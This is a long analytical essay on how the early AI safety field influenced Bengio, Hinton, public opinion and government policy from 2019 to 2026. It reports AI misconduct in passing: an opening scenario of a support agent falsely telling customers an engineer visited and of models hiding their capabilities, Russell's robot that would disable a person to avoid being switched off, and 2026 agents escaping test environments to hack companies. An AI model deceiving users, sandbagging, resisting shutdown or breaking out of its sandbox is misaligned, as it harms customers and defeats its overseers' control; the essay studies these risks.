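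Companies widely adopt automated agents in 2025 for help desks and purchasing, and accidents follow. A telephone company's agent, trained to close complaints quickly, learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises, suppliers sell monitoring software, and everyone carries on. Chips are plentiful because the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, licensed its technology to other firms during the pandemic. When the big companies finally notice in about 2027 that larger models work much better, they can therefore scale up very fast. To outsiders, progress seems to have stalled, partly because the models hide what they can do and nobody thinks to check. By the time anyone is alarmed, AI systems run much of the world's infrastructure.

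The essay states that none of this is evidence, and offers it as a warning against a rival story that critics of the community seldom spell out. In that story, AI arrives later and people use the extra time to make it safe. The essay points out that this depends on somebody wanting to use the time. It also describes how delay could backfire. If chips keep getting cheaper while nobody trains large models, the eventual jump in capability will be bigger and more sudden, with fewer failures along the way to learn from. Christiano had made the same argument in defence of his own work.

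But a story can only show that something is possible, and this one relies on convenient assumptions. Many of the chips for the final rush come from the licensing of ASML's machines, which has no clear connection with whether anybody worried about AI. Nobody in the story notices the danger even when machines are running banks and hospitals, though Turing and Wiener noticed it before such machines existed. If ten steps in such a story each had an 80% chance, the chance of all ten would be about 11%. Some other sequence might lead to the same end, but the vividness of this one isn't evidence of how likely that is. And in the real world, companies founded by people who feared AI have also lost control of AI agents.

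The essay also answers a different question from the one that Open Philanthropy and Tallinn faced. They had to decide whether to support the companies, when MIRI, FHI and the rest of the field would have existed either way. The essay imagines a world without both the worriers and the companies. A the closer comparison is a world in which the same people write the same books and train the same students, but decline the board seat and the shares, and advise young researchers not to build language models. AI might then have come later, with a safety field ready for it but fewer friends inside the laboratories. A critic of the decision needs an account of that world, and nobody has yet written one as detailed as the essay.

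### Helping to cause the thing you predicted

Early AI safety strategists predicted the arrival of powerful, dangerous AI and positioned their field for it. If their support for the AI companies also helped bring it about, the credit they deserve depends partly on how much that support contributed.

In the earlier example of time gained, field-building raised the field's standing in 2023 from 40 to 100, an impact of 60. That assumes ChatGPT would have appeared on the same day anyway. If it would have come two years later without the field's early members, standing in 2023 might have been only 10, making the impact 90. The extra 30 units come entirely from ChatGPT's earlier release, which critics say lost the world two years. Defenders who claim those units have to accept responsibility for the lost time, while critics should admit that the earlier release also made the public concerned sooner.

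Christiano argued that ChatGPT closed a gap between what language models could do and what people thought they could do, and that GPT-4 would probably have closed it anyway. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. On that view, an easy-to-use chatbot brought public attention forward by months and powerful AI forward by weeks at most. That would be a good trade for anyone who wanted the public to worry, except that investors were paying attention too.

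The community's forecasts also deserve slightly less credit if the community itself sped up AI. A speedup of a few days wouldn't matter, but if safety-minded researchers sped AI up by three years, then some of the people who predicted in the 2010s that it would come early were right partly because others in their community helped build it.

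## Why Bengio and Hinton changed their minds

In the spring of 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who had done most to make modern AI possible, began to warn that people might lose control of it. They were the two most cited computer scientists in the world, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun of Meta. MIRI's chief executive thought their statements had been pivotal in winning public attention. The early strategy deserves much of the credit for that if Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because of arguments that MIRI, FHI and others had prepared, and less if they were responding to the AI systems themselves.

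### Bengio before ChatGPT

Bengio had known about these arguments for roughly ten years. David Krueger already feared that AI could cause human extinction when he came to Montreal to study under Bengio. Krueger later told Canada's parliament that he had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that nobody was really thinking about it. Bengio supervised Krueger's master's degree but told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that he hadn't paid much attention to the subject. Funding didn't change his mind either, though by 2017 his group had received one of Open Philanthropy's largest academic grants.

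In 2019 Bengio read a preprint of *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Russell objects to the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and assume it is the right one. A powerful machine could do great harm pursuing an objective that is slightly wrong. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear to them.

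*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves Bengio's comments from that year. The online exchange followed "Don't fear the Terminator", an article in which LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Russell replied by describing a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. If the chance of interference is 1%, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of delivering the coffee from 99% to 100%. Nothing in its reward counts against pressing the button, so it will do so even without hatred or a survival instinct.

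LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards, and that a second machine could always stop the first. Bengio asked the questions and summarised both sides. He suggested that they disagreed because LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, since the remaining risk was existential. Bengio agreed that research should start, but he thought such machines were "not for tomorrow" and went on trying to make AI reason better.

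### What ChatGPT added

Bengio gave his fullest account in the summer of 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that he had understood Russell's argument intellectually but thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He expected society to enjoy the benefits of AI long before then, and it seemed hard to him to design safety measures for a kind of machine nobody had invented yet.

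When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, even though he thought OpenAI had probably just used more computing power and more or better data. This troubled him because he had argued in his own papers that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients these systems lacked. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply them. He now put human-level AI five to 20 years away, with 90% confidence.

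Bengio described his change of mind to Lovely as "one plus one equals two". He already believed from Russell's book that making AI safe was hard, and ChatGPT persuaded him that there might be little time to do it.

The effects of Russell's argument and ChatGPT may be better described as multiplying than adding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT raises someone's estimate of the chance of human-level AI within 20 years from 10% to 90%. If Russell has convinced them that such a system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, their estimate of the overall risk rises from 1% to 9%. If they dismiss his argument and put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, their estimate rises from 0.01% to 0.09%. Both estimates rise ninefold, but only the first gives much cause for alarm. Russell's argument would then have contributed to the alarm even though it had achieved little by itself.

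That cannot be the whole explanation. In an April 2026 interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Bengio told Rob Wiblin that he found even a 1% chance of something going terribly wrong unacceptable. By that standard he had reason to act in 2019, when he had already written that it wasn't clear people could solve the problem. He told Wiblin that the reason for the delay was psychological, as he was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about it. It took love for his children to overcome that wish, because reason alone was too weak.

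Wiblin was uneasy with this kind of explanation, because critics similarly explain people's fear of AI by saying they have read too much science fiction. Such an explanation could also excuse a delay of any length. But Bengio is describing his own failing, which makes him more believable than someone describing an opponent's.

After ChatGPT came out, existing AI safety research had more effect on Bengio. He read more of it and talked to people who thought everything would be fine, but their answers didn't reassure him. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that its backers include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. The early organisations' help is easier to see in what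 Bengio did after changing his mind than in the change itself.

### How his story has varied

| When | What Bengio said had moved him | Earlier arguments he mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Unexpectedly fast progress, and the danger to democracy | He distanced himself from "long-termism" |
| Summer 2023 | A much shorter forecast, and fear for his grandson | Russell's book |
| Autumn 2023 | A much shorter forecast added to Russell's argument | Russell's book and Krueger |
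| January 2026 | Trying ChatGPT, and fear for his grandson | None |
| April 2026 | ChatGPT, and love for his children | Russell's book, Krueger and other writing on AI safety |

Bengio's earliest account differs most from the others. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, written soon after he signed the pause letter, he worried mainly about people using AI to manipulate voters or gather power. He treated AI that harms people against its programmers' wishes as a longer-term risk that was harder to predict. Asked whether such fears were science fiction, he pointed to discrimination and to drones that can kill. He did not mention Russell's book.

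Bengio may have learned more between April and the summer, since he says his views shifted gradually, or he may have chosen the reasons most likely to persuade the public. Either way, his account that ChatGPT completed Russell's argument dates from several months after he signed, when he had had time to put his thoughts in order.

Accounts of Bengio's change of mind also contain smaller inconsistencies. TIME reports that he had a "visceral" reaction when he encountered ChatGPT, but in his own essay he begins by looking for its errors. In January 2026 he told Goldman that he had started to understand the possibility of catastrophe about three years earlier, though he had discussed it in detail with Russell in 2019. In an interview at Davos that same month, published by Pomeroy and Whiting as *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, he described the turning point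 as mostly emotional. Three months later he mentioned Russell and Krueger again.

In all of these versions, he changed course only after AI had improved faster than he expected. The comments from 2019 confirm what he believed before that.

### Hinton's different route

Hinton told The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". He had worried about autonomous weapons and fake news, but not about machines replacing people.

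In May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton explained in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023) why he had changed his mind. A year or two earlier, Google's language model PaLM had explained to him why jokes were funny, which he had long used as a test of whether a machine really understood. He was also struck that chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain, yet knew thousands of times more than any person. This suggested to him that they had a better way of storing what they learned.

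His third reason was that copies of a digital model can share what they learn much faster than people can. Engineers can run 10,000 copies of the same model, let each learn from different data, and combine the results by copying the connection strengths. The copies can share trillions of bits a second this way, while people talking to each other share hundreds at most. Brains can't do this because no two are wired alike. Hinton told RNZ (2024) that he had realised this in early 2023 while trying to make AI use less energy. For 50 years he had assumed that making AI more like the brain would improve it, and he now suspected that the digital version was already better.

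None of these reasons came from writers on AI risk. They led Hinton directly to a concern about danger. He told The Spectator that if this was a better form of intelligence, "it'll replace us". The wiki page *Yoshua Bengio* quotes him as saying that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 or less.

Hinton did use one of the field's central arguments. At a conference that same month, he said that a machine able to choose its own subgoals would soon realise that gaining control helps with almost any other goal. This is close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Brown, who reports the talk in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, doesn't say where the idea came from. Hinton may have picked it up from Russell or Bostrom, or worked it out himself.

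Hinton has been fairly cool toward the field's best-known writers. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he called Yudkowsky's certainty that AI will kill everyone "extreme", and said the same of the view that people will always stay in control. He admitted that his own estimate of 10 to 20% was a gut feeling. He had also told PBS that controlling AI could not be left to philosophers, because the people building it would learn more from small experiments. He named nobody, but much of MIRI's and FHI's early work was the kind of theory he had in mind.

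Hinton's account has changed less over time than Bengio's. In 2026 he said that "a combination of two things" had alarmed him, and again began with the jokes, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*. PaLM impressed him before ChatGPT was famous, so his change of mind owed more to language models in general than to ChatGPT.

### Two witnesses, and a third who disagreed

Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Their agreement is more impressive because neither was just following the other, but they had watched the same technology improve over the same months, and both had spent their careers on neural networks. They also soon began to share reasons. In his summer essay, Bengio credited Hinton's May talk with explaining the advantages of digital minds.

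LeCun is the obvious comparison. He had won the same prize, he could use the same chatbots, and Russell had put the argument to him directly. Yet in Fortune (2023) he rejected calls to slow AI research, and he has since said that today's systems pose no catastrophic risk. So an expert could know both the argument and the technology and remain unconvinced.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

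Two short documents made these private changes of mind public. The Future of Life Institute organised the first, an open letter that Bengio signed on 29 March 2023, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The Center for AI Safety released the second two months later.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
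| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority |
| Signatures | More than 1,000 at first, over 27,000 by early May | More than 350 at release |
| Bengio | Signed, and advised on the draft | Signed |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed |
| Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | Did not sign | Signed |

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI charities, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories, including Musk, Tallinn and MIRI's Soares, saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. The text leaked early, and pranksters added false names before the institute tightened its checks.

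Open Philanthropy had paid for little of this. It had given the institute $1.9 million by 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* lists a far larger gift, $665.8 million in 2021, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. If that figure is roughly right, Weiss-Blatt's claim that nearly 90% of the institute's money came from Musk cannot be true of its whole history. Open Philanthropy contributed much more to the extinction statement, as the main funder of the Center for AI Safety.

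Krueger says he initiated the extinction statement. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that it had only 22 words and no list of policies so that people who disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies could all sign it. The center showed it first to Hinton and a few other prominent experts, and it then reached the AI companies.

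The wording affected who would sign. Hinton had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought its request was "completely unrealistic", though he allowed that it might be a sensible way to get media attention. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could hardly have signed a demand to stop their own main projects. Hinton and the three executives could all sign a sentence that committed them to nothing in particular, but the lack of commitment also made the sentence weaker.

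The organisers chose the words and the date, and collected and checked the names. The signatories brought reputations that no charity could have supplied. Hinton had already made headlines by leaving Google, so he did not need an organiser to be heard. But Bengio first spoke out publicly in March, when the pause letter gave him an occasion. His worry had been growing all winter, so he would probably have spoken out within months anyway, though perhaps less prominently.

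The organisers may have helped less famous people more than they helped Bengio and Hinton. Krueger says researchers had feared for their careers if they talked about extinction, and Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private. In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, Bengio likewise says that many people had kept quiet for fear of being judged. The surveys of AI researchers support these accounts, since many respondents were already worried before ChatGPT. Such people don't need to be persuaded of the risk, so a public list only has to show them that respected colleagues share their concern.

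Hinton later became more willing to ask for drastic measures. In October 2025 he and Bengio signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. The Future of Life Institute wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. This was a much bigger request than the six-month pause, which Hinton had once thought hopeless.

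### How much the arguments did

Bengio and Hinton are a sample of only two, and people pay attention to them partly because they changed their minds. Researchers who read Russell, saw ChatGPT and carried on as before seldom give interviews about it. Memory is also a problem, because people who have publicly reversed their position naturally look for a story that makes sense of the change, and they usually name a turning point when an interviewer asks for one.

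The best-supported conclusion is also the least favorable to the early strategy. Before 2022, the argument was not enough to change what Bengio did, even though he had a student who was worried, a clear book to consult and a long debate with the book's author. The evidence is comments he wrote in 2019, so it doesn't depend on his memory.

It is less certain that Bengio needed the argument. He says in later accounts that he did, which is plausible, but the reasons he gave in April 2023 were mostly ones a person could reach by using ChatGPT and thinking about elections. Without Russell and Krueger, he might have worried about misuse first and about loss of control months or years later. Even then, the early organisations could claim only part of the credit for Russell. Russell had advised the Future of Life Institute, but it is unclear how much the institute or FHI influenced his book.

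Hinton became worried by another route, starting from what language models could do and a technical comparison with the brain. By his own account, he had ignored warnings about extinction until then. If he had never heard of MIRI or FHI, he would probably still have left Google worried, but he would have found fewer people who had already thought about what to do next.

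## Public opinion and governments after ChatGPT

Most voters and ministers could not judge language models as experts, as Hinton and Bengio could, yet their concern about AI also rose in 2023. Repeated polls show roughly when public concern rose, and comparing governments gives some idea of how much it mattered to have advisers who had prepared.

### More concerned than excited

Comparable long-term data on public opinion about AI is rare, according to Our World in Data. The best American series that spans ChatGPT's release comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

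| Date of survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The latest round covered 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, so the first row is a little less comparable with the rest.

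OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, Pew found almost the same level of concern about AI as the year before. By August 2023, concern was 14 points higher, mostly because fewer people felt equally concerned and excited.

Overall public concern then levelled off, staying between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026, even though AI improved enormously and the number of people working on AI policy multiplied. So neither better AI nor more field-building steadily makes the public more worried. Concern did change within age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

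Pew's question is about daily life, so someone who fears for their job counts as concerned even if they have never heard of existential risk. In 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

### Asking about extinction

The polling company YouGov has asked Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) reports that 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in early summer 2023. AI was the only cause whose share had grown, but it was still far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). People thought extinction within their lifetime no more likely than before.

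Support for government contingency plans against AI was already rising before ChatGPT, from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022, and it reached 64% in 2023. Musk's and Hawking's warnings may have caused some of the rise before ChatGPT, or the pandemic may have made people keener on contingency plans.

In the United States, Monmouth University Poll (2023) compared telephone surveys from April 2015 and January 2023. The share of people at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44% of 1,005 adults to 55% of 805, a larger increase than sampling error would normally produce. The second survey took place before Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed a newspaper columnist and before the open letters of that spring.

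Other answers hardly changed. The share who thought AI would do society more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023. People had become more afraid of extinction, but not gloomier about jobs or the quality of life. With only two surveys nearly eight years apart, nobody can tell whether the fear grew slowly or in the eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

YouGov has also asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It began asking after ChatGPT's release, so there is no earlier baseline. Within the series, concern fell and then recovered.

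| Date of survey | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not given | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The first figure comes from a three-question YouGov poll, and the second from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The trade site MarketingProfs reported the third, and YouGov (2025) reported the last two. Some of the fall may reflect differences between very short and longer polls, but that cannot explain the recovery in 2025.

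By 2026 concern about AI ending humanity had also become partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in 2026. Both groups had watched the same technology improve, so progress in capabilities alone doesn't explain the gap well. Liberals may have come to associate AI companies with a president they disliked.

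All these levels depend heavily on wording. "How concerned are you?" can mean "how likely is it?" or "how bad would it be?", so people may report concern about extinction even if they think it unlikely. In April 2023, the same month as YouGov's 46% result, Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 Americans and found that 72% worried little or not at all about AI. People can also give answers that seem inconsistent. According to an Android Central (2025) headline, most of the 1,770 Americans in a YouGov survey expected AI to destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is right, at least a tenth of respondents gave both answers, although these are not strictly contradictory because AI could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence.

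Fear of extinction does not make AI a political priority either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue, only about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, almost the same as the 6% among all voters.

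### What caused the jump

Most of the rise in concern recorded in polls came in the first half of 2023, but too much happened in those months to identify the cause from the polls alone. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot and OpenAI released GPT-4. Students began to hand in essays written by ChatGPT, Hinton left Google, and two charities organised the pause letter and the extinction statement. The early AI safety field contributed to the letter and the statement, so it caused some of the rise. Nobody ran a survey experiment that could have separated the effect of the headlines from the effect of the chatbots.

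Pew's December survey rules out the simplest explanation, that the release of ChatGPT alarmed people at once. They may have become alarmed only after a few months of using it or reading about it. YouGov's British survey took place within days of the extinction statement, so it may have caught the effect of that week's news.

The news did not dominate how people thought about AI. In the spring of 2023, 17% of Britons said their first thoughts about AI concerned humanity's survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found 18% in November, when Britain hosted a summit on the subject. Both times, about half thought first of jobs and everyday life.

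The years before ChatGPT are a better test of the early strategy's direct effect on the public. In Britain, about six years of bestselling books, famous supporters and Oxford research coincided with a rise from 5% to 7%. Even if the field caused the whole rise, it was tiny compared with what followed. Monmouth's figures are consistent with a larger effect in the United States but don't establish one. If the early work mattered much, it was probably through the few people who advised governments, since most voters had never encountered its ideas.

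### Policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments suddenly take up some subjects and neglect others. In the late 1970s, he interviewed officials, legislators' staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), his book on the subject, distinguishes three processes that mostly run separately: people notice problems, specialists work out proposals among themselves, and politics changes with elections and the public mood.

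A policy window opens when an event or a change of government makes people in power look for something to do. It usually closes soon, because attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the matter. That leaves no time to develop a proposal from scratch, so people who already have one and know whom to call have the advantage. One of Kingdon's interviewees compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave.

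On this theory, preparation affects which policies governments adopt when an opportunity arises, but it does not create the opportunity. Without prepared AI safety advisers, governments would still respond to an event, and whoever else was ready would shape the response. Italy's data protection authority, for example, could act under existing privacy law without anyone having to believe in existential risk. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month.

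The theory is easy to misuse in hindsight, because anyone can find some event shortly before a new policy and call it a window. It is more useful for comparing governments that experienced the same event but had different people available.

### Britain in 2023

Britain had prepared more than most countries. FHI and its governance programme had developed in Oxford, Cambridge had its own centre for existential risk, and DeepMind was in London. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government promised to take seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", so the field's vocabulary appeared in an official document 14 months before ChatGPT. But this had little practical effect. The government's white paper on AI regulation, published on 29 March 2023, was mainly about encouraging innovation and left the work to existing regulators.

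Policy changed over the following three months. In April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, partly to build up Britain's AI industry. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. After the extinction statement came out on 30 May, he told the public that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (quoted by YouGov). In June he announced an international summit on AI safety.

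Two investors did the most to turn this attention into institutions. Ian Hogarth, who became the taskforce's chair in June, had founded a music company and invested in AI firms, including Anthropic. In April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, who helped set up the taskforce and then prepare the summit, had co-founded a company that backs technology startups. Neither owed his career to Open Philanthropy or FHI, though Hogarth knew the field's arguments.

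Many of the people the taskforce brought in came from AI safety. Bengio and Christiano joined its advisory board, and Krueger helped plan its research. Another recruit, Jade Leung, had helped build the governance centre that grew out of FHI and then worked at OpenAI. The taskforce also worked with the Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research and Christiano's Alignment Research Center, whose staff had already tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. These organisations had people and methods ready when the government had £100 million to spend and wanted to start within weeks.

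The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for governments. The countries also agreed to support an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Bengio.

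Without the early organisations, Britain might well have held a summit anyway. Sunak was interested in technology, and Britain, having recently left the European Union, wanted to lead in some field. But he would probably have turned to the national AI institute and to university departments, many of which worked on bias, privacy and industrial uses. A new body staffed from these places would have been slower to test whether models could help people make weapons or showed signs of escaping control. This is the clearest example of the early groundwork affecting what a government did, though the government's alarm had other causes.

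### France and the European Union

France had excellent AI researchers but few organisations working on existential risk. In September 2023 its prime minister set up a commission on generative AI, chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. Its members included LeCun and Arthur Mensch, head of the new French AI company Mistral. The commission's March 2024 report focused on investment and keeping France competitive.

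This fits Kingdon's theory, but the two countries also differed in their industries. The founders of Britain's leading AI laboratory, which Google owned, had signed the extinction statement, while France had a young national company that strict rules might hurt. LeCun, the most famous French AI scientist, also rejected the danger, though he worked for an American company. A comparison of only two countries cannot separate these influences from that of field-building.

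France's industry looks especially important in the history of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use, with stricter duties for uses such as hiring or policing. General-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks, did not fit this scheme. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that argued for covering them. Governments began to discuss them in late 2021, and in May 2022 France, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, proposed duties for their makers. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so member states had settled almost all of the text before the release.

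ChatGPT turned the rules on general-purpose models from an obscure part of the EU's AI Act into its most contested one. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose specific duties on the developers of these models. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, had campaigned against strict rules. The December 2023 compromise imposed some duties on developers of all general-purpose models and extra duties on developers of the most powerful ones. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations was presumed to be in the second group.

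France proposed duties for general-purpose AI in 2022 but opposed binding ones in 2023. Field-building in France had hardly changed in between, but Mistral had been founded. The early argument over general-purpose AI probably helped, because it gave negotiators a draft to strengthen once ChatGPT had made the subject urgent. Even so, the European Parliament was still writing its own version when ChatGPT appeared, and would surely have added something about general-purpose AI anyway.

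### The retreat of 2025

The names of the international summits reflected the change in mood. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, and France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Vice-President J. D. Vance said in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and President Emmanuel Macron promoted more than €100 billion of planned investment in French AI.

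Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. The retreat was smaller than the new name suggests, because the institute kept its staff and continued to test models for dangerous abilities, which many in the early field cared about more than bias. But the government now talked about AI mostly as a source of growth. Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, had written the government's plan for AI opportunities the month before.

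President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June his administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" too.

Public opinion doesn't explain this retreat well. Pew found 51% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in 2024 and 50% in 2025. When Trump took office, fear of extinction was lower than in 2023, and Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved gradually until 2025. But concern didn't fall sharply enough to explain such a change of policy. An election, competition with China and the hope of economic growth are more likely causes.

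### September 2026

Official concern returned about a year and a half after the Paris summit. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. By 14 September Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for slower development. On 29 September the White House signed an accord of voluntary safety commitments with AI companies.

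Ten months earlier, Trump's adviser David Sacks had blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The administration acted within weeks of the warnings, even though the field had not won it over through patient persuasion.

Pollsters found strong support for caution that month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans feared AI would harm people on its own initiative and wanted to slow its development without stopping it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

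Much of this concern predated the September warnings. In December 2025, YouGov found 75% of 1,287 British adults concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found 80% of Americans concerned about AI, though that question did not mention human survival. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was almost the same in March and September. The events did intensify political feeling about AI, though not equally in both parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

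### What the swings imply

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of people working full-time on AI safety and AI safety policy grew from about 400 to about 1,100. Government interest rose in 2023, fell in 2025 and rose again in 2026. The field's growth cannot by itself explain why government interest changed direction twice. The timing of these shifts came from new chatbots, a change of president and escaped AI agents.

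The groundwork may still have mattered. In 2021 Britain had prepared people but no alarming event, and the result was one sentence in a strategy document. Italy had the event in 2023 but little AI safety groundwork, and the dispute that followed was about privacy. Britain, which had both that year, set up an institute that tests models for catastrophic dangers. One case of each kind is weak evidence, but the pattern fits the idea that groundwork and events multiply each other's effects.

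Institutions can also outlast the political conditions that produced them. Britain's institute survived a change of government and name. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, after the political mood had changed. Biden's order, however, lasted less than 15 months. If the early field influenced all three, it achieved more where it helped create something the next government could not easily cancel, or did not want to.

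The events of 2026 fit this account less well. A government with little sympathy for the field responded to dangerous AI systems and to alarmed company leaders, which suggests that a serious enough event can prompt a government to act without friendly advisers inside it. But Hubinger had worked at MIRI, and Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy on the risks of AI ten years before. Some of the groundwork was by then inside the companies, where it would not show up in polls or the usual histories of lobbying.

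### A funded network in Washington

A rival explanation is that existential risk reached the top of the agenda because rich donors paid to put it there. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a POLITICO report from the end of 2023, described effective altruists spread across the White House, federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. One biosecurity researcher called this "an epic infiltration". Open Philanthropy had funded staff in all three Senate offices that Majority Leader Schumer had asked to look into AI. It had also given more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, an old and respected think tank, for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND then played a crucial part in drafting Biden's executive order.

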